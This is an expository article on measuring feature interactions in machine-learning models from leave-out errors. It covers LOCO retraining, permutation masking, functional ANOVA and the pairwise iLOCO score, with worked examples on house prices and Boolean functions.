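# Detecting feature interactions in machine-learning models from leave-out errors

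## Prediction error, additive models and feature interactions

A feature interaction is a joint effect of two or more input variables that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace the subject back to the nineteenth-century field trials of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at the Rothamsted experimental station. Those trials had a factorial design, which tests combinations of treatments instead of varying one treatment at a time. Ronald Fisher argued in the 1920s that only such designs could give information about interactions. Random forests and neural networks learn interactions that nobody specified, so their users have to work out afterwards which features interact. One way is to remove features, singly and together, and measure how much the prediction error increases.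 This method requires a measure of prediction error and an exact definition of interaction.

### Fitted models, held-out data and losses

A dataset for prediction has one row per case (such as a house or a patient), one column per feature, and a column for the target, the quantity to predict. A learning algorithm takes the rows and returns a fitted model, a function that turns feature values into a prediction. In regression the prediction is a number, and in classification it is usually a probability for each class. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) writes the target as $Y = f_{\text{true}}(X) + \epsilon$, a true function of the features plus noise. The fitted model $\hat f$ only approximates $f_{\text{true}}$, and much of the difficulty with interactions comes from the difference between the two.

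A model's error on its training rows is a poor guide to its error on new data, since a flexible model can come close to memorising those rows. Analysts therefore set some rows aside and compute the error on this held-out data. The average loss over the held-out rows estimates the expected prediction error $E[L(Y, \hat f(X))]$, where the loss $L$ scores one prediction against one outcome. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025) simulated 500 rows in the basic set-up of *iLOCO*, the paper that introduced the interaction score at the centre of recent work on left-out errors. For the data-splitting version of the score, they trained on half of the rows and evaluated on the other half.

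Four losses matter here. Squared error is $(Y - \hat f(X))^2$. Zero-one error is 1 if the predicted class is wrong and 0 if it is right. Log loss, or cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true class. The fourth loss is one minus that probability. Little and colleagues write it as $1 - \hat Y$, which makes sense as an error only if $\hat Y$ is the probability of the true class.

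| Probability given to the true class | Squared error | Zero-one error | Log loss | One minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The best prediction depends on the loss. Expected squared error is lowest when the model predicts the conditional mean of the target, and expected log loss is lowest when it predicts the true class probabilities. Zero-one error depends only on which class has the highest predicted probability. If the loss is one minus the predicted probability of the observed class, its expected value is linear in the predicted probabilities, so the best prediction assigns probability 1 to the most likely class. For example, if one class occurs 70% of the time, predicting 0.7 for that class gives an expected loss of 0.42, while predicting 1.0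 gives 0.30. Under log loss, predicting 1.0 would give an infinite expected loss.

Removing a feature that the target depends on can also leave the loss unchanged. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which one feature sets the mean of the target and another sets only its spread. The best model under squared error does not use the second feature, but log loss on a full predicted distribution would increase if that feature were removed.

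### Interaction as a failure of additivity

The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* illustrates the idea with two models that price houses from location and size.

| Location | Size | Model without interaction | Model with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Big | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Good | Small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Bad | Big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Bad | Small | 150,000 | 150,000 |

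In the model without interaction, a big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in either location, and a good location adds 50,000 for either size. A base price and two separate effects reproduce all four predictions. In the other model, a big house costs 100,000 more in a bad location and 200,000 more in a good one, so separate effects for size and location can't reproduce the predictions. To measure the interaction, we add the predictions for a big house in a good location and a small house in a bad one, then subtract the other two. This gives 300,000 + 150,000 − 200,000 − 250,000 = 0 for the first model and 100,000 for the second.

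Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, state the general rule. Features $j$ and $k$ interact in a function $F$ if the change in $F$ that comes from changing $x_j$ depends on the value of $x_k$. If they do not interact, then

$$F(x) = f_{\setminus j}(x_{\setminus j}) + f_{\setminus k}(x_{\setminus k}),$$

where the first function does not use $x_j$ and the second does not use $x_k$. Both may use any of the other features. In $x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, for instance, features 1 and 2 each interact with feature 3 but not with each other.

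Friedman and Popescu say that three features have no three-way interaction if $F$ is a sum of three functions, each of which omits a different one of the three. The function $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3$ has this form because each term omits one feature, so it has three pairwise interactions but no three-way one. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ cannot be written this way, so it has a three-way interaction. In a three-way interaction, the interaction between two features changes with the third. For example, size, location and age interact jointly if the premium for a house that is both big and well placed is 100,000 for new houses and 40,000 for old ones, but not if it is 100,000 at every age.

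Tsang and colleagues extend the same definition to a group of any size, and they stress that an interaction need not be a product. The function $\sin(x_1 + x_2)$ has an interaction, and so does a sentiment model that classifies "not good" as negative. They also note that a three-way interaction implies an interaction in each of its pairs. This follows from the definition, because if $F$ is the sum of a part without $x_1$ and a part without $x_2$, those two parts, plus a third equal to zero, satisfy the condition for having no three-way interaction.

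For smooth functions, a common test for an interaction between features $j$ and $k$ is whether the mixed derivative $\partial^2 F / \partial x_j \partial x_k$ differs from zero. Tsang and colleagues point out that this test fails for neural networks built from piecewise-linear units. Definitions based on sums of functions avoid this problem.

### Additivity depends on the scale

The house prices without an interaction are additive in money but not in logarithms, because the larger size multiplies the price by 1.5 in a good location and by 1.67 in a bad one. Whether size and location interact therefore depends on the scale used for price.

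Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, discuss a 2002 study of lung cancer in which the choice of scale mattered in practice. Compared with people who neither smoked nor had asbestos exposure, the relative risk was 21.7 for smokers without asbestos exposure, 10.2 for exposed non-smokers, and 43.1 for people with both. If the excess risks added, the joint figure would be 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9. If the risks multiplied, it would be 21.7 × 10.2 = 221.3. The observed 43.1 is significantly below the multiplicative figure and not significantly above the additive one, though its confidence interval is wide (20.1 to 88.6). The data therefore show a negative interaction on the logarithmic scale and no clear interaction on the scale of risk itself.

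*Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity of effects* (2023) reports a consensus among epidemiologists for judging biological interaction by additivity of effects, and recommends a model that works directly in differences of probability. Machine learning has no comparable agreement. A classifier has at least two natural outputs, a probability and its log-odds, and whether two features interact can depend on which one is used.

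Some interactions remain under every increasing transformation of the outcome. Berrington de González and Cox describe a cohort in which one type of hormone-replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67). Because the association changes direction with weight, no such transformation can make the effects of therapy and weight additive.

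### The functional ANOVA decomposition

The definition so far gives a yes or a no. Putting a size on an interaction takes a way to divide up a function, and the standard one is the functional ANOVA decomposition, which goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. It splits a function of independent features into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on:

$$f(X) = f_\emptyset + \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(X_j, X_k) + \dots$$

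Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give the formula for each term:

$$f_S(X_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, E[f(X) \mid X_T].$$

The constant $f_\emptyset$ is the average output. The term $f_1$ is the average output at a given value of feature 1, minus the constant. To get $f_{12}$, we take the average output at given values of features 1 and 2, subtract the two one-feature averages, and add the constant back because the subtraction removed it twice. This is the same calculation as in the house-price example, with averages in place of a reference house.

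If the features are independent, every term other than the constant averages to zero and no two terms correlate. The variance of the output is therefore the sum of the terms' variances, where $V_T$ is the variance of the term for feature set $T$. If the features are correlated, the formula no longer isolates pure interactions, and the terms' variances need not sum to the variance of the output.

Three small functions illustrate these variances. Their inputs are independent random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. AND returns 1 if both of its bits are 1. XOR returns 1 if its two bits differ. Three-bit XOR returns 1 if an odd number of its three bits are 1.

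For AND the average output is 1/4. Given $x_1$, the average is $x_1/2$, so $f_1 = x_1/2 - 1/4$, which is always either 1/4 or −1/4. The term $f_2$ has the same form. What remains for the pair is

$$f_{12} = x_1x_2 - \tfrac{x_1}{2} - \tfrac{x_2}{2} + \tfrac14 = (x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12),$$

and this also has size 1/4 everywhere. Each of the three variances is 1/16, and together they make 3/16, the variance of AND.

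The average output of XOR is still 1/2 when one bit is known, so both one-feature terms are zero. The pair term is always 1/2 or −1/2 and accounts for all of the variance, which is 1/4. In three-bit XOR, the average is still 1/2 when two bits are known, so the three-feature term accounts for all of the variance.

| Function | Each single feature | Each pair | Triple | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
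| AND | 1/16 | 1/16 | none | 3/16 |
| XOR | 0 | 1/4 | none | 1/4 |
| Three-bit XOR | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A quicker way to get the same numbers is to write each function as a weighted sum of products of bits coded as +1 and −1. O'Donnell (2012) shows in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that every function of such bits has a unique expansion of this kind, and that its variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. With $z = 1 - 2x$, AND becomes $\frac14(1 - z_1 - z_2 + z_1z_2)$ and XOR becomes $\frac12(1 - z_1z_2)$. Squaring the coefficients gives the values in the table. For fair bits, this expansion is the same as functional ANOVA, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, though they add that real data rarely consist of fair bits.

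$V_T$ depends on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the function. Suppose each input bit of AND is 1 with probability $p$. Then $V_{12} = p^2(1-p)^2$ and $V_1 = V_2 = p^3(1-p)$. The interaction accounts for a third of the variance at $p = 0.5$, about 5% at $p = 0.9$, and about 82% at $p = 0.1$.

In three-bit XOR, features 1 and 2 interact by Friedman and Popescu's definition, because whether flipping $x_1$ raises or lowers the output depends on $x_2$. But $V_{12}$ is zero and $V_{123}$ is positive, so checking only the pairwise $V$ terms would miss the interaction. A group of independent features interacts if and only if $V_T$ is positive for at least one set $T$ that contains the whole group.

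### Three questions about one interaction

For the house-price model with the premium of 100,000 for big houses in good locations, we can ask whether the model combines size and location, whether combining them improves its predictions, and whether buyers in fact pay extra for the combination. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

Testing whether the model combines the features requires only the model and some inputs, not the actual sale prices, because the answer depends on the function the model computes.

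Testing whether combining features improves prediction requires outcomes, a loss and held-out data. Friedman and Popescu generated 5,000 rows with 100 features, only eight of which affected the target. The target included a three-way interaction and a pairwise one. They measured average absolute error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the median. The result was 0.69 for a linear model, 0.61 for a model with a separate flexible curve for each feature, and 0.49 for a model that could also combine features. Allowing interactions clearly reduced error here, but comparing whole models does not identify which features were responsible.

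The choice of loss also matters. Suppose a class has a true probability of 0.6 when two binary features are both absent, 0.7 when only one is present, and 0.95 when both are. These probabilities are not additive, so a model that captures the interaction has a lower log loss than an additive one. But both models predict the same class in every case, so their zero-one errors are identical.

The hardest of the three questions to settle is whether the features interact in the real world. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain strong interactions that are absent from the true relationship, especially if features are nearly copies of each other. If the target is $x_1^2$ and $x_2$ is almost equal to $x_1$, a model that computes $x_1x_2$ will predict very well, but it gains nothing over a model that uses $x_1$ alone and describes a joint effect that does not exist.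 A model can also miss an interaction that does exist. An additive model fitted to plentiful XOR data will predict about 1/2 for every row, giving a squared error of 1/4, against zero for a model that combines the bits. Even a real statistical interaction in the population has, in the words of Berrington de González and Cox, "no necessary implication" of a biological one.

Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data depends on who needs it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a loan applicant whom a bank has turned down with a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response. The applicant needs to know what the bank's model does, even if the model is wrong. The biologist wants to learn about the genes rather than any particular model, because many other models might fit the data equally well.

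Leave-out errors bear most directly on the question about prediction, where they come in two kinds. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, distinguish the predictive power that a given model gets from a set of features from the power that the best possible model could get from them. For example, an additive model of XOR gets no predictive power from the two bits, while the best possible model uses them to predict the target perfectly.

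## Retraining without a feature and masking it in a fixed model

We can measure how much worse a model predicts without a feature in two ways. We can train a new model without the feature, or we can keep the fitted model and replace the feature's value with one drawn from other data, which is called masking. Masking needs a replacement value because a fitted model requires a value in every column. In one simple case, the increases in error measured by the two methods differ by a factor of exactly two. In other cases, one method finds an increase in error and the other finds none.

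With retraining, the left-out error difference for a set of features $S$ is

$$\Delta_S = E\big[L(Y, \hat f^{-S}(X_{\setminus S}))\big] - E\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big],$$

where $\hat f$ is the model fitted on all features, $\hat f^{-S}$ is the model fitted without those in $S$, and $X_{\setminus S}$ stands for the remaining features. The expectations run over new rows, with both fitted models held fixed. When $S$ is a single feature $j$, the quantity $\Delta_j$ is known as LOCO, for leave-one-covariate-out.

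### LOCO step by step

Jing Lei, Max G'Sell, Alessandro Rinaldo, Ryan Tibshirani and Larry Wasserman proposed LOCO in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the rows at random into a training half and a held-out half.
2. Fit a model to the training half, using all the features.
3. Run the same learning algorithm on the same training half without feature $j$.
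4. On each held-out row, subtract the full model's error from the reduced model's error, then take the mean or the median of these differences.

Lei and colleagues used absolute error and preferred its median to its mean, which a few extreme rows can dominate. They tried the method on 200 simulated rows with 500 features, only five of which affected the target. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero, kept those five and 12 irrelevant features. Leaving out any of the five clearly raised the median held-out error, while the changes for the other 12 were around zero.

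Step 3 leaves open whether to retune each reduced model. Lei and colleagues repeated the lasso's cross-validation for every reduced model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, tuned each learner once on the full feature set and reused those settings for the reduced models. This saves a lot of computing, but they point out that the settings may not suit the reduced models. A badly tuned reduced model makes the missing feature look more important than it is.

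Two years after the proposal, Tibshirani (2018) reviewed the method's strengths and weaknesses in a talk, *LOCO: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. LOCO works with any learning algorithm, makes no assumption about the distribution of the data, and needs only one extra fit per feature. However, the result has no natural scale, and it depends on the algorithm and on how many rows are used for training. In an example with the same design as the one above, the 20 features tested for a random forest included only three of the five real ones. Tibshirani suggested dividing the difference by the typical spread of the target, which at least makes it comparable across problems.

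A drawback is that the result applies only to models trained on one particular half of the data. A new split gives new models and so changes the quantity being estimated. Most people would rather know how important a feature is to the algorithm on average over training sets of that size, and Tibshirani called distribution-free inference for that average an open problem.

$\Delta_j$ can be negative for fitted models, although Little and colleagues state in passing that it must be non-negative by definition. Their claim holds if both models are the best possible ones, since adding features cannot increase the lowest achievable error. But in least-squares regression with $n$ training rows and noise variance $\sigma^2$, each useless feature adds roughly $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error, so its $\Delta_j$ is slightly negative on average.

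### Masking and the coalition loss

Leo Breiman's permutation importance for random forests (2001) is the best-known form of masking. It shuffles one column, runs the unchanged model on the shuffled data, and records the rise in error. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the same idea with two independent rows. Their measure is the model's expected loss when feature $j$ comes from one row and the outcome and all the other features come from the other. They estimate it by averaging over all $n(n-1)$ pairs of different rows or, with less computation, by splitting the sample in two and swapping the feature between the halves. They mostly report the ratio of this loss to the ordinary loss, so a value of 2 means the loss doubles. The difference between the two losses is the version comparable to $\Delta_j$.

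Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, give a formula that covers any group of features. For a row with features $x$ and outcome $y$, the coalition loss is

$$L(S; x, y) = E_{Z \sim p_{\text{bg}}}\Big[\ell\big(f(m_S \odot x + (1 - m_S) \odot Z),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $p_{\text{bg}}$ is the background distribution, which supplies the replacement values $Z$. The mask $m_S$ has a 1 for each feature in $S$ and a 0 for every other feature, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The input to the model therefore has the row's own values for the features in $S$ and background values everywhere else. Note that $S$ is the set of features the formula *keeps*, while in $\Delta_S$ it is the set we leave out. With $p$ features in all, the masked counterpart of $\Delta_S$ is

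$$\Delta_S^{\text{mask}} = E\big[L(\{1,\dots,p\} \setminus S;\, X, Y)\big] - E\big[L(\{1,\dots,p\};\, X, Y)\big].$$

Aghilar and colleagues use coalition losses to divide each feature's contribution into unique, redundant and synergistic shares.

The error from masking a feature is defined relative to a background, which supplies the replacement values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares several options, including fixed default values, uniform random values, values drawn separately for each missing feature, and values drawn jointly. When we mask a pair of features, joint draws take both replacement values from the same background row and preserve their correlation, while separate draws break it. Aghilar and colleagues accept that the background determines what they measure. In their experiments on small simulated problems, switching between uniform random bits and values resampled from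 the data left the rankings stable, with a median relative change of under 10%.

### What each method measures

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for feature importance, distinguish three things that importance can describe: one fitted model, a learning algorithm, and the true relationship in the population. Masking describes the fitted model, while retraining describes the algorithm. Retraining comes close to describing the population only if the algorithm predicts nearly as well as possible. Fisher and colleagues point out that retraining compares two models, so it does not measure how much either relies on the feature. They call the result "algorithm reliance".

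Two kinds of model show how much this matters. In all the cases below, the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is squared error, and the retrained models find the best available prediction.

Suppose the target is $x_1$ plus noise, all features are independent, and the fitted model is $x_1 + 0.3\,x_3x_4$. The product is a spurious interaction fitted to noise in the training rows, and it adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the error on held-out rows. Retraining without $x_3$ removes the product and lowers this error by 0.09. Masking $x_3$ only replaces a useless product with a random one, so the error doesn't change and we miss a term that the model computes. On the training rows, the product fits some of the noise, and if least squares chose the coefficient, masking $x_3$ raises the error by about 0.18. Masked errors on training data can therefore suggest interactions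 that the target doesn't contain.

A spurious interaction can also predict well, as in the earlier model that computes $x_1x_2$ for a target of $x_1^2$. If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, retraining without $x_2$ does not increase the error. Masking $x_2$ gives an error of $E[X_1^2(X_1 - X_2')^2] = 3 + 1 = 4$, where $X_2'$ is the replacement value. That is twice the error of always predicting the mean. Both results are correct, because the original model depends on $x_2$ but a retrained model can predict equally well without it.

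Now let the target be $x_1$ plus noise, keep $x_2$ as an exact copy of $x_1$, and let the model use only $x_1$. Masking $x_1$ raises the error by 2, and masking $x_2$ doesn't change it. Retraining without just one of them doesn't change the error either, because the new model can use the other.

| Target | Fitted model | Left out | Retraining | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ + noise, independent features | $x_1 + 0.3\,x_3x_4$ | $x_3$ | −0.09 | 0 |
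| $x_1^2$, with $x_2 = x_1$ | $x_1x_2$ | $x_2$ | 0 | 4 |
| $x_1^2$, with $x_2 = x_1$ | $x_1x_2$ | both | 2 | 4 |
| $x_1$ + noise, with $x_2 = x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1$ + noise, with $x_2 = x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ + noise, with $x_2 = x_1$ | $x_1$ | both | 1 | 2 |

Masking results for identical features are also fragile, because they depend on how the model splits its weight between the features. Every model of the form $a x_1 + (1-a)x_2$ makes the same predictions on real data, but masking $x_1$ gives $2a^2$, which can be zero or arbitrarily large. Fisher and colleagues therefore report the range of reliance on a feature among all models with nearly the best accuracy. If even the top of that range is low, analysts can safely drop the feature, whichever model they use next.

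Explaining a loan rejection to the applicant requires masking or a similar method, because retraining would describe a model that the bank does not use. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for a measurement needs to retrain, because the alternative is a model built without that measurement.

### Why masking gives twice the retraining difference

Suppose the loss is squared error, the features are independent, and the fitted model equals the true conditional mean $\mu(X) = E[Y \mid X]$. Then $Y = \mu(X) + \epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero given $X$. Let $S$ be the set of features we leave out and $C$ the set of remaining features.

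The best prediction without $S$ is the average of $\mu(X)$ given $X_C$. Its error is the noise variance plus the variance of $\mu(X)$ that remains once we know $X_C$, so

$$\Delta_S = E\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_C)\big].$$

For masking, draw replacement values $X_S'$ from the distribution of $X_S$. The masked model's error is

$$E\big[(Y - \mu(X_S', X_C))^2\big] = E[\epsilon^2] + E\big[(\mu(X_S, X_C) - \mu(X_S', X_C))^2\big].$$

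The cross term vanishes because $\epsilon$ averages to zero given the features and the replacement values are independent of it. Since $X_S$ is independent of $X_C$, the two values of $\mu$ in the last term are independent draws from the same distribution once we fix $X_C$. The expected squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. Therefore

$$\Delta_S^{\text{mask}} = 2\,E\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_C)\big] = 2\,\Delta_S.$$

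The retrained model predicts the average of the possible outcomes, while the masked model predicts one of them at random. Because the masked model's prediction varies as well as the outcome, its average squared error includes that variation twice.

The AND of two fair bits is an easy check. Without $x_1$, the best prediction is $x_2/2$. Its squared error is 0 when $x_2 = 0$ and 1/4 when $x_2 = 1$, so $\Delta_1 = 1/8$. With $x_1$ masked, the model is wrong only when $x_2 = 1$ and the replacement bit differs from the real one. This happens a quarter of the time, so the masked difference is 1/4.

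*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) includes a factor of 1/2 in its masked score for this reason, which makes the score equal to LOCO. Software does not always include this factor, so anyone comparing a masked score with a retrained one should check. The order of averaging also matters. The coalition loss computes a loss for each background draw and then averages the losses, while some other methods average the model's predictions first and then compute a single loss. For independent features and a perfect model, that averaged prediction equals the retrained model's prediction, and the factor of two disappears.

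The relation does not hold for other losses. For the same AND function under zero-one error, the best model without $x_1$ can always predict 0 and is wrong a quarter of the time, as often as the masked model. Under log loss, the retrained model's loss is about 0.35, while the masked model's loss is infinite because it gives probability 0 to outcomes that occur.

### Unrealistic inputs

The standard objection to masking is that it evaluates the model on rows that could never exist. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model with sex and pregnancy as features, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) adds the examples of retired children and people who finished school before they were born.

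Such rows would do little harm if the model were correct everywhere, but the training data doesn't constrain its output for them, so that output depends on how the algorithm extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with a target that depended only on $x_1$ and a second feature, $x_2$, whose correlation with $x_1$ was 0.9. They fitted random forests to 200 rows at a time. Near the data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, some trees predicted from $x_1$ and others from $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many rows into those corners, so $x_2$ appears to matter even though it has no effect on the target. Neural networks' predictions away from the data varied widely from one fit to the next.

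In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 rows with a target linear in ten features, the first five of which had identical coefficients. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked them above the other three for both random forests and neural networks, and frequently above a feature whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear regression kept the right order despite the correlation, so the misranking required both correlated features and a flexible learner.

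Masking accurately shows that the forest computes a function of $x_2$. I think this justifies masking for an auditor who worries about unusual inputs, but it is a weak justification for anyone who wants to know why the model predicts well on ordinary ones.

The more common approach is to draw the replacement value conditionally on the features we keep, so a man is never marked as pregnant. One method fits a model that predicts feature $j$ from the others, then adds a residual from a random row to each prediction. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) shows that this works for jointly Gaussian features. It goes wrong if the residuals depend on the other features. For example, if 10% of the women in the data are pregnant, a pregnant woman's residual is 0.9, and adding it to the prediction of 0 for a man gives him a pregnancy value of 0.9. The xplainfi package therefore also offers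 samplers based on trees and forests, which can handle categories. All these methods need an extra model of the features, and its errors affect the score.

With conditional draws, the factor of two also holds for correlated features, because the two values of $\mu$ are again independent draws from the same distribution given $X_C$. An example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen can be used to check this. The target is $ZW$ plus noise, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent with variance 1, and a third feature $Q$ has correlation $\rho$ with $Z$. Retraining without $Z$ raises the error by $1 - \rho^2$, or 0.19 when $\rho = 0.9$, because $Q$ partly replaces $Z$. For the same $\rho$, masking $Z$ in the perfect model raises the error by 0.38 with conditional draws and by 2 with ordinary draws.

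But conditional draws remove much of the difference between masking and retraining, because the score then depends on how the features relate to each other as well as on what the model does. In the earlier example, the model uses $x_1$ and ignores its exact copy $x_2$. Given $x_2$, the only possible replacement for $x_1$ is its actual value, so the error does not change and $x_1$ scores zero, although it is the only feature the model uses.

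Hooker and Mentch found the same thing in their simulation. Retraining, conditional draws, and shuffling followed by retraining all produced the same ranking and lowered the scores of the two correlated features. The most reliable way they knew to see what such features contribute was to remove or shuffle them in pairs and then retrain the model.

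## The pairwise score from left-out errors

Leaving features out in pairs also gives a test for interactions. Little and colleagues define the iLOCO score of features $j$ and $k$ as

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = \Delta_j + \Delta_k - \Delta_{jk}.$$

Here $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta_k$ are the increases in error from leaving out each feature alone, and $\Delta_{jk}$ is the increase from leaving out both. If the two features contribute separately, the joint increase equals the sum of the single ones and the score is zero. If some of the model's accuracy comes from combining them, removing either feature loses that accuracy, so the loss is included in both $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta_k$ but only once in $\Delta_{jk}$. Subtracting $\Delta_{jk}$ from $\Delta_j + \Delta_k$ therefore leaves that loss in the score once.

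We can check this on the two house-price models. Suppose the four kinds of house are equally common, each model's prices are exactly right, and the loss is squared error with prices in thousands. In the model with the interaction, the best prediction for a well-placed house of unknown size is 300, the average of 400 and 200, and it is off by 100. For a badly placed house, the best prediction is 200, and it is off by 50. Leaving out size therefore gives an average loss of (10,000 + 2,500)/2 = 6,250.

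| Left out | Model without interaction | Model with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,500 | 6,250 |
| Location | 625 | 3,125 |
| Both | 3,125 | 8,750 |
| iLOCO score | 0 | 625 |

The premium of 100,000 for big houses in good locations corresponds to a functional ANOVA term of plus or minus 25,000 for each kind of house. The score is the variance of that term, $25^2 = 625$ when prices are in thousands.

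To estimate the score, we train four models on the same rows: one with all the features, one without $j$, one without $k$ and one without either. On each held-out row, we add the errors of the two models that lack one feature, then subtract the errors of the full model and of the model that lacks both. The average over the rows is the estimate. Noise in the target adds the same amount to all four expected errors, so it cancels out when we add two and subtract two.

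### The score as a sum of variances

The result for house prices is a case of a general rule. Assume squared error, independent features, and models that all predict as well as possible. The previous section showed that $\Delta_S = E[\operatorname{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_C)]$, where $\mu$ is the conditional mean of the target and $C$ is the set of features we keep. Now split $\mu$ into its functional ANOVA terms. A term that uses any feature in $S$ averages to zero when we average over that feature, so the best prediction without $S$ is the sum of the terms that use none of its features. The error rises by the variance of all the other terms:

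$$\Delta_S = \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} V_T.$$

For one feature, the sum runs over every set that contains $j$. For a pair, it runs over every set that contains $j$, $k$ or both. When we add $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta_k$, we count a set with only one of the two features once and a set with both of them twice. Subtracting $\Delta_{jk}$ takes away one count of each, which leaves

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = \sum_{T \supseteq \{j,k\}} V_T.$$

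This sum is the superset variance of the pair. With three features, $\text{iLOCO}_{12} = V_{12} + V_{123}$. With four, it also includes $V_{124}$ and $V_{1234}$. The score therefore measures every interaction that involves both features, regardless of how many other features are in it.

A second formula for the same quantity connects it to the definition of interaction as a failure of additivity. Let $R$ stand for the remaining features, and let $X_j'$ and $X_k'$ be fresh independent draws of the two features. Then

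$$\text{iLOCO}_{jk} = \tfrac14\, E\Big[\big(\mu(X_j, X_k, R) - \mu(X_j', X_k, R) - \mu(X_j, X_k', R) + \mu(X_j', X_k', R)\big)^2\Big].$$

The expression in the brackets is the four-way subtraction from the house-price example. Any ANOVA term that lacks $j$ or $k$ cancels. A term that contains both features appears four times with uncorrelated values, so it contributes $4V_T$ to the expected square. Dividing the expected square by four gives the superset variance. For the houses, the two draws differ in both size and location a quarter of the time, and then the subtraction gives plus or minus 100. The expected square is 10,000/4 = 2,500, so the superset variance is 2,500/4 = 625.

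Under the assumptions, this formula implies that the score cannot be negative and is zero only if the features do not interact by Friedman and Popescu's definition (apart from differences on inputs that have probability zero). If the features are correlated, for example, the score can be negative.

Fitted models also depart from the ideal. For example, an additive model of XOR predicts no better with the bits than without them, so all four errors are equal and the score is zero.

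Overfitting has a smaller effect. Suppose least squares fits a coefficient to each feature and to each product of two features, and neither $j$ nor $k$ affects the target. As the previous section noted, each useless coefficient adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error. In the score, the increases from coefficients that involve only one of the two features cancel, just as the features' separate effects would. The increase from the coefficient on $x_jx_k$ remains, so the score is about $-\sigma^2/n$ on average. With a noise variance of 1 and 250 training rows, this is −0.004. A real interaction between these features with a variance below 0.004 would also have a negative score on average, because estimating its coefficient would add more error than including the interaction would remove.

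### Scores for small functions

The Boolean functions from the first section show how the score behaves for interactions of different sizes. Their inputs are independent fair bits, and the loss is squared error.

| Function | One bit left out | Two bits left out | iLOCO score of a pair | Variance of the pair's own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1/8 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
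| XOR | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| AND of three bits | 1/16 | 3/32 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Three-bit XOR | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

For AND, the score is 1/8 + 1/8 − 3/16 = 1/16. For XOR, leaving out one bit already makes the target unpredictable, so leaving out the other adds no error, and the score is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/4.

In three-bit XOR, each pair also scores 1/4, and all of that score comes from the three-way term. For the AND of three bits, half of each pair's score comes from the pair's own term and half from the three-way term.

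Because pairs share these larger terms, we cannot treat their scores as fractions of the variance. In three-bit XOR, the scores of the three pairs add up to 3/4, but the variance of the function is only 1/4. The scores rank pairs by how much accuracy depends on having both features available at once, which may be useful for finding features that must stay together in a dataset. They don't show whether two features, such as two genes, interact without a third.

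Single and pairwise removals cannot always provide it. Take three independent inputs that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compare these two functions:

$$z_1z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1z_2z_3.$$

The first function has only pairwise interactions and the second has only a three-way one. In both, leaving out any one feature raises the squared error by 2 and leaving out any two raises it by 3, so every pair scores 1. The functions differ only when we leave out all three features, which raises the error by 3 in the first and 4 in the second.

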